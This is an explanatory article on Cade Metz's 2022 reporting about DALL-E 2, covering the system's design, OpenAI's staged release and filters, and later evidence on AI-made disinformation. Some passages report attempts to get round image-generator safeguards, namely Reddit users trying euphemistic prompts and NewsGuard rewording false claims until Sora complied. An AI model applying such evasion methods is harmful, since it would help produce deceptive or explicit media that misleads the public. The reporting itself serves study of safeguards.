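# Cade Metz's coverage of DALL-E 2 and AI image generation

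## What did Cade Metz report about DALL-E 2 in April 2022?

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, unveiled DALL-E 2, an image generator that turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. The New York Times published Cade Metz's *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* the same day. Metz told general readers what the system could do and roughly how it worked, and reported experts' worries about fakes and bias. DALL-E 2 is now several generations old. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes the risks and safeguards of a newer image generator.

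Metz is a technology correspondent at the Times who covers artificial intelligence, driverless cars and robotics, and previously wrote for Wired, according to Penguin Random House's profile, *Cade Metz*. His first book, *Genius Makers* (2021), is about the people who built modern AI. He studied English at Duke University but spent his summers as a programming intern at IBM, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz*.

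DALL-E 2, the system Metz wrote about, followed the first DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. The first DALL-E was a neural network, a mathematical system loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain. A computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, bit by bit as it works through examples. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes the system as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the company's text generator. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues trained it on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). They converted each picture into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, and the network learned to continue a caption with picture codes, one after another, much as GPT-3 continues a sentence with words. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the system tended to confuse which colour belonged to which object as the number of objects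 increased, and that rewording a caption could ruin the result.

Metz calls DALL-E 2 only "DALL-E", or the latest version of it, though the two systems share a purpose but little of their technical design. OpenAI reports on its *DALL·E 2* page that evaluators who compared the two preferred the newer one 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption.

### The demonstration

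OpenAI did not let outsiders use DALL-E 2 on their own, so Metz watched while Alex Nichol, one of the researchers behind it, typed the prompts. Nichol began with "a teapot in the shape of an avocado" and got ten different dark green teapots, some with pits and some without. "DALL-E is good at avocados," he told Metz. "Cats playing chess" produced two fluffy kittens on either side of a board with 32 pieces between them. One picture of "a teddy bear playing a trumpet underwater" had small air bubbles rising from the end of the trumpet, though nobody had asked for bubbles. When Nichol then erased the trumpet and asked for a guitar, one appeared between the bear's arms.

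The system got two prompts wrong. For "put the Eiffel Tower on the moon", it drew the tower with the moon overhead. "A living room filled with sand" produced something closer to a construction site. Small changes in wording helped. When Nichol asked for "a piano in a living room filled with sand", the system produced what looked like an indoor beach.

Metz deserves credit for printing the failures, since one of DALL-E 2's makers ran the session that produced every picture in the article. But a few prompts on one afternoon cannot show how often the system failed, and the article gives no rate. Metz does warn that it "often fails to understand" a description, and that proved fair.

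Besides Nichol, Metz quoted four people. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, warned of "crazy, worrying applications" that included deepfakes. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, welcomed systems that combine "multiple, intersecting streams of information" but also worried about disinformation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, said "This is not a product", which was the company's reason for adding filters and a watermark and limiting access to a small group of testers. Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had already built and released a simpler imitation based on OpenAI's paper on an early version of DALL-E. He told Metz that "people need to know that the images they see may not be real."

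Two of the five speakers worked for OpenAI, and Metz does not report that any of the other three had tried DALL-E 2. Those three discuss this kind of technology in general, so they are reasonable sources on where image generators might lead but not on how well DALL-E 2 worked.

### How the system worked, and how Metz explained it

Metz explains in a few paragraphs how DALL-E 2 works. A neural network finds patterns in "millions of digital images" and their captions, and learns to link words with pictures. When someone types a prompt, the system "generates a set of key features" that the picture might include, such as the line at the edge of a trumpet or the curve at the top of a teddy bear's ear. A second neural network, a diffusion model, then turns those features into pixels.

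Metz's account can be checked against OpenAI's paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), which came out the same day. The system it describes builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that does not draw anything. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and their captions. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the image embedding, and the other half turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training used batches of 32,768 picture-caption pairs and adjusted both halves so that the two lists from a true pair pointed in nearly the same direction, while the lists from mismatched pairs (over a billion possible per batch) pointed apart. After training, a photograph of a corgi and the words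 "a photo of a corgi" have similar embeddings.

DALL-E 2 runs this backwards. From a caption it produces an image embedding, and from the embedding a picture. In the paper's notation, with *y* for the caption, *z* for the image embedding and *x* for the picture:

P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) × P(*z* | *y*)

The last factor is handled by a network called the prior in the paper, which takes the caption and produces a possible embedding for a matching picture. The factor before it is handled by the decoder, which draws a picture to fit that embedding and also receives the caption. Because many pictures can match one caption, the prior produces just one of many possible embeddings, and running it again on the same caption gives a different embedding and a different picture.

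Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the system needs a prior at all, since CLIP already turns captions into embeddings of the right length. Using small versions of their models, they fed the caption's own embedding to the decoder as though it had come from a picture. The resulting pictures were passable but clearly worse, scoring 16.55 against 7.99 with the prior on a standard measure of how far a system's pictures are from real ones, where lower is better.

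The decoder is a diffusion model. To train one, researchers add random noise to pictures and have the network learn to take it away again. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, here with the embedding as a guide. What comes out is tiny, 64 pixels by 64, and two further diffusion models enlarge it. The sizes in the paper are these:

| Part | What it produces | Parameters | Noise-removal steps |
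|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | an image embedding | 1 billion | 64 |
| Decoder | a 64 × 64 picture | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| First enlarger | a 256 × 256 picture | 700 million | 27 |
| Second enlarger | a 1,024 × 1,024 picture | 300 million | 15 |

That adds up to 5.5 billion parameters without CLIP, less than half the size of the first DALL-E. The enlargers never receive the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that it made no difference. Whatever the prompt contributes has to be in the picture by the time it is 64 pixels wide. (These figures are for the research models. For the public preview OpenAI trained similarly sized models for longer, with some changes of design and on a larger, filtered set of pictures, so what Nichol demonstrated was probably a close relative of the system in the paper.)

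Metz correctly outlines the two main stages. The first turns words into some description of a picture, and the second, a diffusion model, turns that description into pixels. He leaves out a detail that matters little to a newspaper reader, which is that the better of the paper's two priors (the first-stage models) is also a diffusion model, one that cleans up a noisy list of numbers instead of a noisy picture.

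The phrase "key features" is a bigger problem. An embedding is a list of about a thousand numbers, with information about the picture spread across them, but the phrase suggests a list of parts, such as the trumpet's edge and the bear's ear, that the second network assembles. Ramesh and colleagues examined what embeddings record by reducing them to their 20 most informative dimensions, drawing the result, and then restoring dimensions until they had 320. One photograph first came back as some sort of food, perhaps with a container, and became tomatoes and a bottle with more dimensions. They also decoded the embedding of a single painting several times. The clock and the surrealism stayed, but shapes and positions changed.

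The embedding holds some information about form, but Metz's examples, such as the exact line at the edge of a trumpet, are the sort of detail that the decoder makes up anew each time. It would have been more accurate to say that the first network produces a numerical summary of a picture that might suit the caption, and the second generates a picture to suit the summary. Smithsonian Magazine repeated Metz's description of the summary as a list of parts, along with the story of the Eiffel Tower.

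### Why the moon ended up in the sky

The difference between a summary and a parts list matters most when the system fails. With a parts list, "put the Eiffel Tower on the moon" should be easy, since both parts are familiar and only need arranging, but a summary tends to lose the arrangement.

Ramesh and colleagues do not discuss that prompt, but their section on limitations covers a similar one, "a red cube on top of a blue cube". DALL-E 2 handled this worse than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator with almost the same decoder but no intermediate CLIP embedding. The researchers suspected that the embedding captures red, blue and cubes without firmly tying each colour to its cube. They also gave the decoder embeddings of existing pictures, so that the prior did not have to predict them. The decoder still swapped the colours of objects and got their relative sizes wrong, which suggests that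 the problem lies in the embedding. The decoder also received the caption, in the hope that this would help with such cases, but it made little difference.

A commenter under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an early user's long write-up of experiments with the system, plausibly suggests that CLIP loses track of which object is on top because its training seldom required that information. To match a photograph of the Eiffel Tower by moonlight with its caption among 32,768 candidates, CLIP needs to detect a tower and a moon, and it will almost never encounter a rival caption with the same two objects in reversed positions. An embedding that means roughly "Eiffel Tower, moon, night" is therefore enough, and a decoder trained on photographs then puts the moon where photographs usually show it. The same reasoning would explain why adding a piano, which is usually found indoors, makes a sandy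 scene look more like a living room. Nichol's wording may also have contributed, since CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely phrased as instructions.

This is an inference, and the cubes support it less than they seem to, because they mainly test colours and sizes, while the Eiffel Tower prompt tests the word "on". Conwell and Ullman (2022) provided better evidence a few months later in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They wrote 75 plain prompts around 15 basic relations, such as *in*, *on*, *under*, *pushing* and *helping*, took the first 18 pictures DALL-E 2 returned for each, and asked 169 people which ones matched the prompt. On average, people accepted 22% of the pictures overall and 17% of those for physical relations like *on* and *under*.

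In that experiment, people accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana", though both prompts describe the same relation. DALL-E 2 readily drew a spoon in a cup but could not draw a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that even its correct pictures of spoons were probably due to the number of photographs of spoons in cups it had trained on, with little contribution from any understanding of "in". Its picture of the moon above the Eiffel Tower fits this pattern.

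The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 still has a few problems with concepts* collected some related problems from other early users. One asked for a spaceship without an apple and got a spaceship with an apple. Given these failures, Metz's remark that the system "did not quite grasp the idea" of the lunar Eiffel Tower is too mild. It suggests an occasional mistake, but DALL-E 2 usually failed to depict simple relations between objects.

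Later systems did much better. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, gave DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next generator, largely the same prompts. It beat DALL-E 2 on every relation they compared, and for *on*, *in* and *near* average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%. Scores still fell when Fu and colleagues reversed the roles, asking for a rabbit chasing a tiger instead of a tiger chasing a rabbit.

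### What the article leaves out

Metz mentions graphic artists twice, as future users of DALL-E 2 and as people whose tasks it might automate. He does not ask whose pictures it learned from, and the words "copyright" and "consent" do not appear in the article. His figure of "millions of digital images" is far below OpenAI's, which was hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet.

OpenAI had already listed copyright as a concern in a document on the system's risks, published at launch. *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter Fawzi wrote in the same weeks, lists the document's headings, which include economic effects and "Copyright and trademarks". In Fawzi's summary, the copyright section was mostly about the system's output, such as company logos and characters that somebody owns. The summary does not mention whether artists had agreed to their work being used for training. Lawyers soon discussed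 both issues. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said that a system that learns to make Picasso-like works, and makes one that is similar enough, could face an infringement claim.

Metz devotes one sentence of the article to bias, writing that AI systems can show bias against women and people of colour because their training data does. This is true, but it applies equally to hiring programs and chatbots. Metz gives no example from DALL-E 2, although OpenAI's risk document had several. According to Fawzi, they included pictures of nurses that showed mostly women and pictures of chief executives that showed mostly men. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reprinted the document's sample pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. Metz was writing for the day of the launch, which may be why he included none of these examples.

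## How did OpenAI restrict DALL-E 2, and how long did the restrictions hold?

"OpenAI is keeping a tight leash on DALL-E," Metz wrote in April 2022, referring to the small group of testers, the watermark and the filters. Murati, OpenAI's research chief, told him that DALL-E 2 was "not a product" and that the company wanted to learn what the system could do and where it failed, so that it could build in safeguards.

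In this approach, known as staged release, a developer opens a system to a few people first, and to more as it learns how they use it. OpenAI removed the limit on the number of users in less than six months. Its rules about content lasted longer, though the company has rewritten them several times. By late August 2022, anyone who disliked those rules could use a rival system and turn off its safeguards.

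### The pig and the sheep

In Metz's one example of a refusal, DALL-E 2 produced nothing when asked for "a pig with the head of a sheep". OpenAI told Metz that the combination of "pig" and "head" had most likely set off its anti-bullying filters.

A prompt filter checks the words of a request before the generator draws anything. Someone might try to humiliate a classmate by asking for a picture of them with a pig's head, so "pig" and "head" together are a reasonable warning sign. But the request Metz describes had no person in it, and the filter apparently reacted to the words regardless of how they were combined. OpenAI's "most likely" suggests that the company was itself guessing at why the filter had blocked the request.

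Adding words to a filter's list of suspicious terms blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. People can also get around the list by finding words that aren't on it, so OpenAI added other defences. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew counted ten safeguards in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. Among other things, OpenAI removed offensive pictures from the training data, checked finished pictures as well as prompts, and suspended users who entered too many suspicious requests.

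The restrictions seem to have worked well. Casper and colleagues describe Reddit users who tried to get pornography out of DALL-E 2 with phrases like "transparent swimsuit", but failed and often lost their accounts. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from critics of OpenAI, who knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures from the system.

### From 400 users to 1.5 million

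In February 2022, before launching DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to act as a red team and look for harmful or faulty behaviour in the system. One of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only. OpenAI took the advice, according to Vox, and in April about 400 people had access. They were employees, board members, and academics and artists the company had picked, and none could use the pictures commercially. OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, which it gave to selected companies for commercial use while scholars were still testing it for bias.

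OpenAI also published the risk document that Metz's article left out. It was an early system card, a developer's account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards.

OpenAI first widened access to DALL-E 2 on 18 May. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, DALL-E's product manager, Jang (2022), announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list and hoped to speed up later. At 1,000 a week, about 9,000 people would have joined by 20 July, when OpenAI began inviting a million.

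The July announcement, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), also set prices, fifteen weeks after Murati said that DALL-E 2 was not a product. New users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit paid for four pictures from a prompt. Users could now sell what they made, including pictures from the preview.

On 28 September OpenAI dropped the waiting list. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). At that rate, they made as many pictures in a day and a half as the early testers had made in six weeks. OpenAI had rolled the tool out slowly to keep it from people who would use it for disinformation and other harm, according to Michigan Public's *DALL-E is now available to all. NPR put it to work* (2022).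 OpenAI said it could widen access because its filters were more robust and it had new ways to detect misuse. Five weeks later it let developers build DALL-E into their own apps. By then the tool had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

(OpenAI's September announcement ends with a timeline that disagrees with the company's own dated posts. It puts the preview in March, the 1,000 users a week in April and the beta in June, each a month too early. It also gives the number of first users as 200, perhaps because it leaves out the employees whom Vox counted.)

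During the preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces, a rule Jang linked to the biases DALL-E had picked up from its training data. The rules OpenAI described in July were about real people. The company rejected uploads that contained realistic faces, refused attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, and used technical measures to stop the system from producing lifelike pictures of actual individuals. It lifted the ban on uploaded faces that September but kept the rule on public figures for longer.

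### How much misuse did OpenAI find?

Jang's post in May included the first figures on how the testers had behaved. They had made more than 3 million pictures. Of the pictures they downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

Jang did not say how many pictures people had downloaded or shared. Even if it was all 3 million, at most 1,500 were flagged, and reviewers confirmed about 450 of those. The real numbers were probably lower, since people seldom keep everything they generate. About seven in ten flags were false alarms, the same kind of error as in the pig example but at a later stage.

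Four hundred and fifty violations in 3 million pictures is very few, but the count leaves out any harmful pictures that the detection system missed or that users copied from the screen without downloading. It also leaves out pictures that look innocent to a reviewer but can do harm later, when someone posts them on a social network with a false caption.

The choice of testers matters even more. Their good behaviour was poor evidence of what a million strangers would do, because OpenAI had selected most of them, they knew the company was watching, and they could lose access that many others wanted.

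### The copies

Metz warned in his article that although OpenAI could control its own system to some extent, others might soon build something similar and give it to almost anyone. Dayma's free imitation, DALL-E mini, was already out. Its pictures were far less impressive than DALL-E 2's, but it helped make image generation a hobby for some people, according to Michigan Public (2022). By July it had been renamed Craiyon to avoid confusion with OpenAI's system.

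Stable Diffusion was a much better test of the warning. In August 2022, Stability AI, a startup founded in 2020, announced that it would openly release this image generator, which Casper and colleagues consider comparable to DALL-E 2. An open release lets people download the weights (the trained network's parameters) and run the system on their own computers, so the developer cannot refuse a prompt or close an account.

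Stability AI supplied software to detect unsafe pictures, but users could turn it off. It also planned to start giving out the weights on 22 August, but only to people who applied and explained why they wanted them. Somebody leaked them a few days earlier, less than five months after Metz had written "soon".

DALL-E 2 blocked the prompt "Elon Musk holding a Twitter bird" because it named a public figure, but DreamStudio, Stability AI's website for its image generator, produced the picture.

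Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible for what people did with Stable Diffusion. They argue that OpenAI made it less risky for others to fund such a system by proving it was possible, and then described much of its method in a paper. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main source of inspiration, but neither the company nor its users had to accept OpenAI's terms of use. In their view, publishing the method therefore undid OpenAI's restrictions. Casper and colleagues concede that generators of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, but they object that these came too soon, before regulators and safety researchers had time to prepare.

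Casper and colleagues also complain that OpenAI's risk document hardly mentioned copies, although others had already copied GPT-3. This is a little unfair, because Vox quotes a passage from the document in which OpenAI acknowledges that the preview could motivate others "to increase their investment in related technologies", even if it did no direct harm itself. A fairer complaint would be that OpenAI went ahead anyway, and that none of its safeguards dealt with the problem.

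Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, argued for a limited release. He told Vox that researchers cannot foresee every problem, and that letting a small group use a system teaches them what would go wrong in the real world. This is a convincing argument for starting with 400 users instead of a million, but it doesn't answer Casper and colleagues, who object to building and publicising the system in the first place. Vox objected too, arguing that OpenAI already knew about many of the problems and did not need a release to discover them.

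Brundage also said that some OpenAI researchers were keen to get DALL-E 2 out because "others were catching up". There is good reason to believe that others were. University researchers in Germany published latent diffusion, the basic method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2. OpenAI had also helped rivals by releasing CLIP openly and by publishing its paper on GLIDE in 2021.

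So Stability AI did not need the DALL-E 2 paper to learn how to build an image generator. OpenAI's launch probably showed investors and the public how good the pictures could be, which may have brought Stable Diffusion forward by some months, though nobody has measured how many. If the number is small, OpenAI deserves little of the blame for this particular copy, and the earlier publications deserve more scrutiny than Casper and colleagues give them. Brundage also admitted in his remark that competition affected the timing, and releasing a system because rivals are close gives those rivals a reason to hurry.

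By the time OpenAI dropped its waiting list, Stable Diffusion's weights had been public for more than a month. In its announcement, OpenAI credited better safety systems and did not mention competitors. Still, a waiting list does little to prevent misuse when people who mean harm can download a similar model, and it sends paying customers elsewhere.

### The rules after DALL-E 2

On 20 September 2023 OpenAI gave DALL-E 3 to a small group of testers, with a wider release planned for the following month. DALL-E 2 had taken 25 weeks to go from unveiling to open registration. Metz and Hsu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT can now generate images, too* that the new system had tools to prevent sexually explicit images and portrayals of public figures, and that OpenAI was trying to limit imitation of specific artists' styles. This last effort was new and concerned a subject Metz's 2022 article had left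 out.

OpenAI mostly did not plan to block potentially problematic pictures, though. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on safety and policy at the company, told Metz and Hsu that doing so would be "just too broad", because the same picture can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. She also acknowledged that DALL-E 3 could make convincing scenes, such as grainy security-camera footage. Agarwal is right that harm depends on context, and the refused pig shows that a filter that ignores context can block harmless pictures. But OpenAI cannot see where a picture goes after someone downloads it, so the job of preventing harm falls largely to social networks and other publishers.

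DALL-E 3 also added a language model between the user and the image generator. Users typed their requests into ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts and could refuse requests, and separate software then checked the prompts, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. Because a language model can take a whole sentence into account, it should be better than a word filter at recognising that a request for a pig with a sheep's head is not an insult.

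In March 2025, GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, began to generate images itself. OpenAI (2025) described the safeguards in an addendum to the model's system card. Outside red-teamers tried to get around them, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into automatic tests that it could rerun after each change. OpenAI was now measuring mistakes like the one Metz had seen, using the tests to track how often the system produced something that broke the rules and how often it refused when it should have complied.

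Under the addendum, OpenAI also no longer blocked pictures of adult public figures as a class, and it let those who objected opt out. The programmer Simon Willison called the policy much more permissive than DALL-E's. He also uploaded a selfie and got it back with a grizzly bear smiling over one shoulder. OpenAI would have rejected that upload in July 2022.

OpenAI planned to shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to Chatly's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September. In its system card OpenAI warns that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, and describes several layers of checks:

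- A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
- A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, examines the text and any uploaded pictures before the generator starts.
- The same safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested these layers by writing prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and recording the results. The release includes two versions of the generator, Sunburst and Flare.

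| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Most of the prompts led to a safe picture, and with Sunburst the checks stopped about 95% of those that didn't. The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% is not statistically significant, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The results for sexual content show why. The rate there fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, but those percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that the number of unsafe pictures fell from four to one.

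The 1.09% can't be meaningfully compared with the rate from May 2022, when confirmed violations came to about 0.015% of downloaded or shared pictures. In 2022 OpenAI counted the violations it had caught among pictures that mostly well-behaved people made for their own purposes, whereas in 2026 it counted those its checks had missed when every prompt was an attempt to cause one. OpenAI warns that the newer rates do not represent ordinary use.

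The newer rates also don't measure how the system handles harmless requests. A system that refused every prompt would get a perfect score of zero in the last column, and the card has no figure for unnecessary refusals, which the 2025 addendum tracked.

Even a very low rate of misuse now produces many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If 0.015% of those broke the rules, that would be 600,000 a week.

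The watermark has changed too. The one Metz saw was in the corner of the picture, where anyone could crop it off. Images 2.5 uses two less visible marks to show that a picture came from an AI system. One is C2PA metadata, a standard form of attached data that records where a file came from, and the other is SynthID, a hidden signal that Google DeepMind developed and that is part of the image itself. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, which is partly why the hidden signal is there. OpenAI concedes that no single method is enough. The maker of an image generator also has to choose to add these marks, so a picture without them may still have come from an AI system.

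## Did AI images spread disinformation as the article's experts feared?

Metz reported three fears about disinformation in April 2022. Tools like DALL-E 2 could feed online campaigns of the kind that may have helped sway the 2016 presidential election. Etzioni worried that software able to forge text, voices and pictures would raise the already large amount of disinformation online to new levels. Many experts believed that people would one day have to be sceptical of nearly everything they saw online.

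Each fear needs its own evidence. Testing the fear about disinformation campaigns requires knowing who uses the fakes and whether they change any votes. Etzioni's fear requires a count of fakes over time, and the fear about doubt requires studies of whether people still believe genuine pictures. Much of the published evidence shows only what a generator can produce, so it can't establish whether any of these fears came true. Etzioni's prediction has held up best so far. American political campaigns now spend heavily on AI-made video, but there is still no good evidence that AI fakes have decided an election.

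### Metz's later warnings

Metz returned to the subject in April 2023, when Runway, a New York startup, was about to let testers try a system that made videos from a typed description. The four-second clips were choppy and blurry, but Metz (2023), in *Instant videos could represent the next leap in AI technology*, warned that such systems could become a quick way to make misinformation that is hard to detect. Google and Meta had built video generators the year before and kept them from the public for that reason. Runway's chief executive, Cris Valenzuela, thought the technology was too important to stay in a lab.

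The best evidence in the article concerned still pictures. In March 2023, images of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat spread across social media. A construction worker from Chicago had made them with Midjourney, a rival of DALL-E. They fooled Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent years building image generators, some of them at OpenAI. If they could fool him, they could fool almost anyone, but they did little harm.

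Ten months after the Runway report, OpenAI unveiled Sora, whose videos looked to Metz like clips from a Hollywood film. By then, Etzioni had founded a nonprofit to identify political disinformation. He was "absolutely terrified" that such a tool would sway a close election, according to the Times report, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted as *OpenAI unveils AI that instantly generates eye-popping videos* (2024). This fear was more specific than the one he had voiced in 2022. Neither the Runway report nor the Sora report quotes anyone who doubted the danger or gives figures on how much AI-made misinformation there was.

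Metz and Hsu's *OpenAI releases ‘deepfake’ detector to disinformation researchers* (May 2024) describes one attempted remedy, a program that estimates whether an image came from DALL-E 3. They reported that it correctly identified 98.8% of DALL-E 3's images, but OpenAI had not designed it to catch images from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Agarwal, the OpenAI safety researcher, told them that there was "no silver bullet".

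OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), reports that in tests, an early version of its detector caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It flagged only 5–10% of images from other companies' generators.

Even the 0.5% false-positive rate matters when fakes are rare. If a newsroom checked 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL-E 3 and the rest were photographs, the detector would find about 98 of the fakes but could also flag almost 50 genuine photographs. About a third of the pictures it flagged would then be real.

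### What the tools can make

OpenAI released Sora 2, a leading video generator, in September 2025. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how readily Sora 2 would produce falsehoods (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). NewsGuard's analysts took 20 false claims that had recently spread, leaving out those about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse them. They typed each claim in as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two rewordings.

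Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. Many looked like news broadcasts. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, one of which was about a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. A free online tool removed Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes.

Twenty prompts are too few to give a precise rate, and the analysts were trying to get around the safeguards. The result shows that a determined person could get such a video in minutes, but not how many people did or whether anyone believed the videos.

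NewsGuard found three viral Sora videos that people cited as proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The videos drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to think they were real even though the watermark was still there. In the test, Sora had refused to generate nearly the same scene, with the National Guard pepper-spraying left-leaning protesters.

### How people used them

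The most thorough count of AI images in misinformation covers the period just after DALL-E 2. For *AMMeBa* (2024), Dufour, Pathak and colleagues had 83 trained raters go through 135,838 English-language fact checks and record what type of image, video or audio each false claim relied on. The data end in November 2023.

AI images were very rare in these fact checks until early 2023, about a year after Metz's article. Within months they were nearly as common as conventionally edited photographs. But throughout the period, the most common trick was to give a picture, often an unaltered one, a false description. For example, someone might caption a real photograph with the wrong country or year. This costs nothing, and a detector that looks for traces of AI will not catch it.

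Dufour and colleagues also found that fact-checkers' attention affected the figures. They counted how many fact checks each image received, and the number for AI images rose sharply around the time of the Pope pictures and soon fell back. Some of the apparent growth in AI fakes may therefore reflect fact-checkers' greater interest in them. The data are also a poor test of Etzioni's prediction about quantity, because fact-checkers can write only so many articles, however many fakes circulate.

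On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by an account with a paid verification badge that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. US share prices dipped for a few minutes in response and recovered once local officials said that there had been no explosion. The picture was crude, and it probably spread more because of the accounts that shared it than because of its quality.

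Many countries held elections in 2024, which gave researchers a larger test. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One California candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters.

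For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, using a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of US election misinformation in which "cheap fakes", made by slowing a video down or cutting a word out, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one.

Seventy-eight cases worldwide is surprisingly few, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the database may have missed many, and it could hardly include fakes that nobody had exposed. Their cost argument also works better for one fake than for thousands. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 needed 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024). A thousand fakes would cost $1,000 at that price, compared with $300,000 by conventional methods at $300 each.

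Campaigns spent far more on AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026, it had found more than $137 million behind 220 videos made at least partly with AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The final figure was $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

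Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88% of the spending up to October. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, put this down to the party's friendlier attitude to AI. More than 70% of the videos included no disclosure of their AI material. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

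Campaigns paid these sums to show the videos to voters, and not all of the videos were deceptive. Some used AI only for a stock shot such as a handshake. Others did what Metz's experts had feared. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that Talarico never gave.

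Foreign campaigns, the closest match to Metz's comparison with 2016, have also adopted AI, though mostly for writing. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had closed accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operation's claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them, but much of what the centre published was the staff's own research, done without AI.

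The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Its AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the Russians also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. OpenAI can only report on operations that used its products and that it caught. AI helped the Iranian and Russian operators with the work, but they still had to find outlets and an audience.

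### The case against alarm

Some researchers think the warnings were wrong from the start. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) opens with several examples of alarm, including one from Metz's May 2023 article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It argues that people's appetite for false stories limits how much misinformation they consume, and that supply hardly matters. Falsehoods were already free and plentiful before image generators existed, yet most people saw very few. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumed most of them, and sought them out. If that group already has all it wants, more fakes will mostly go unseen.

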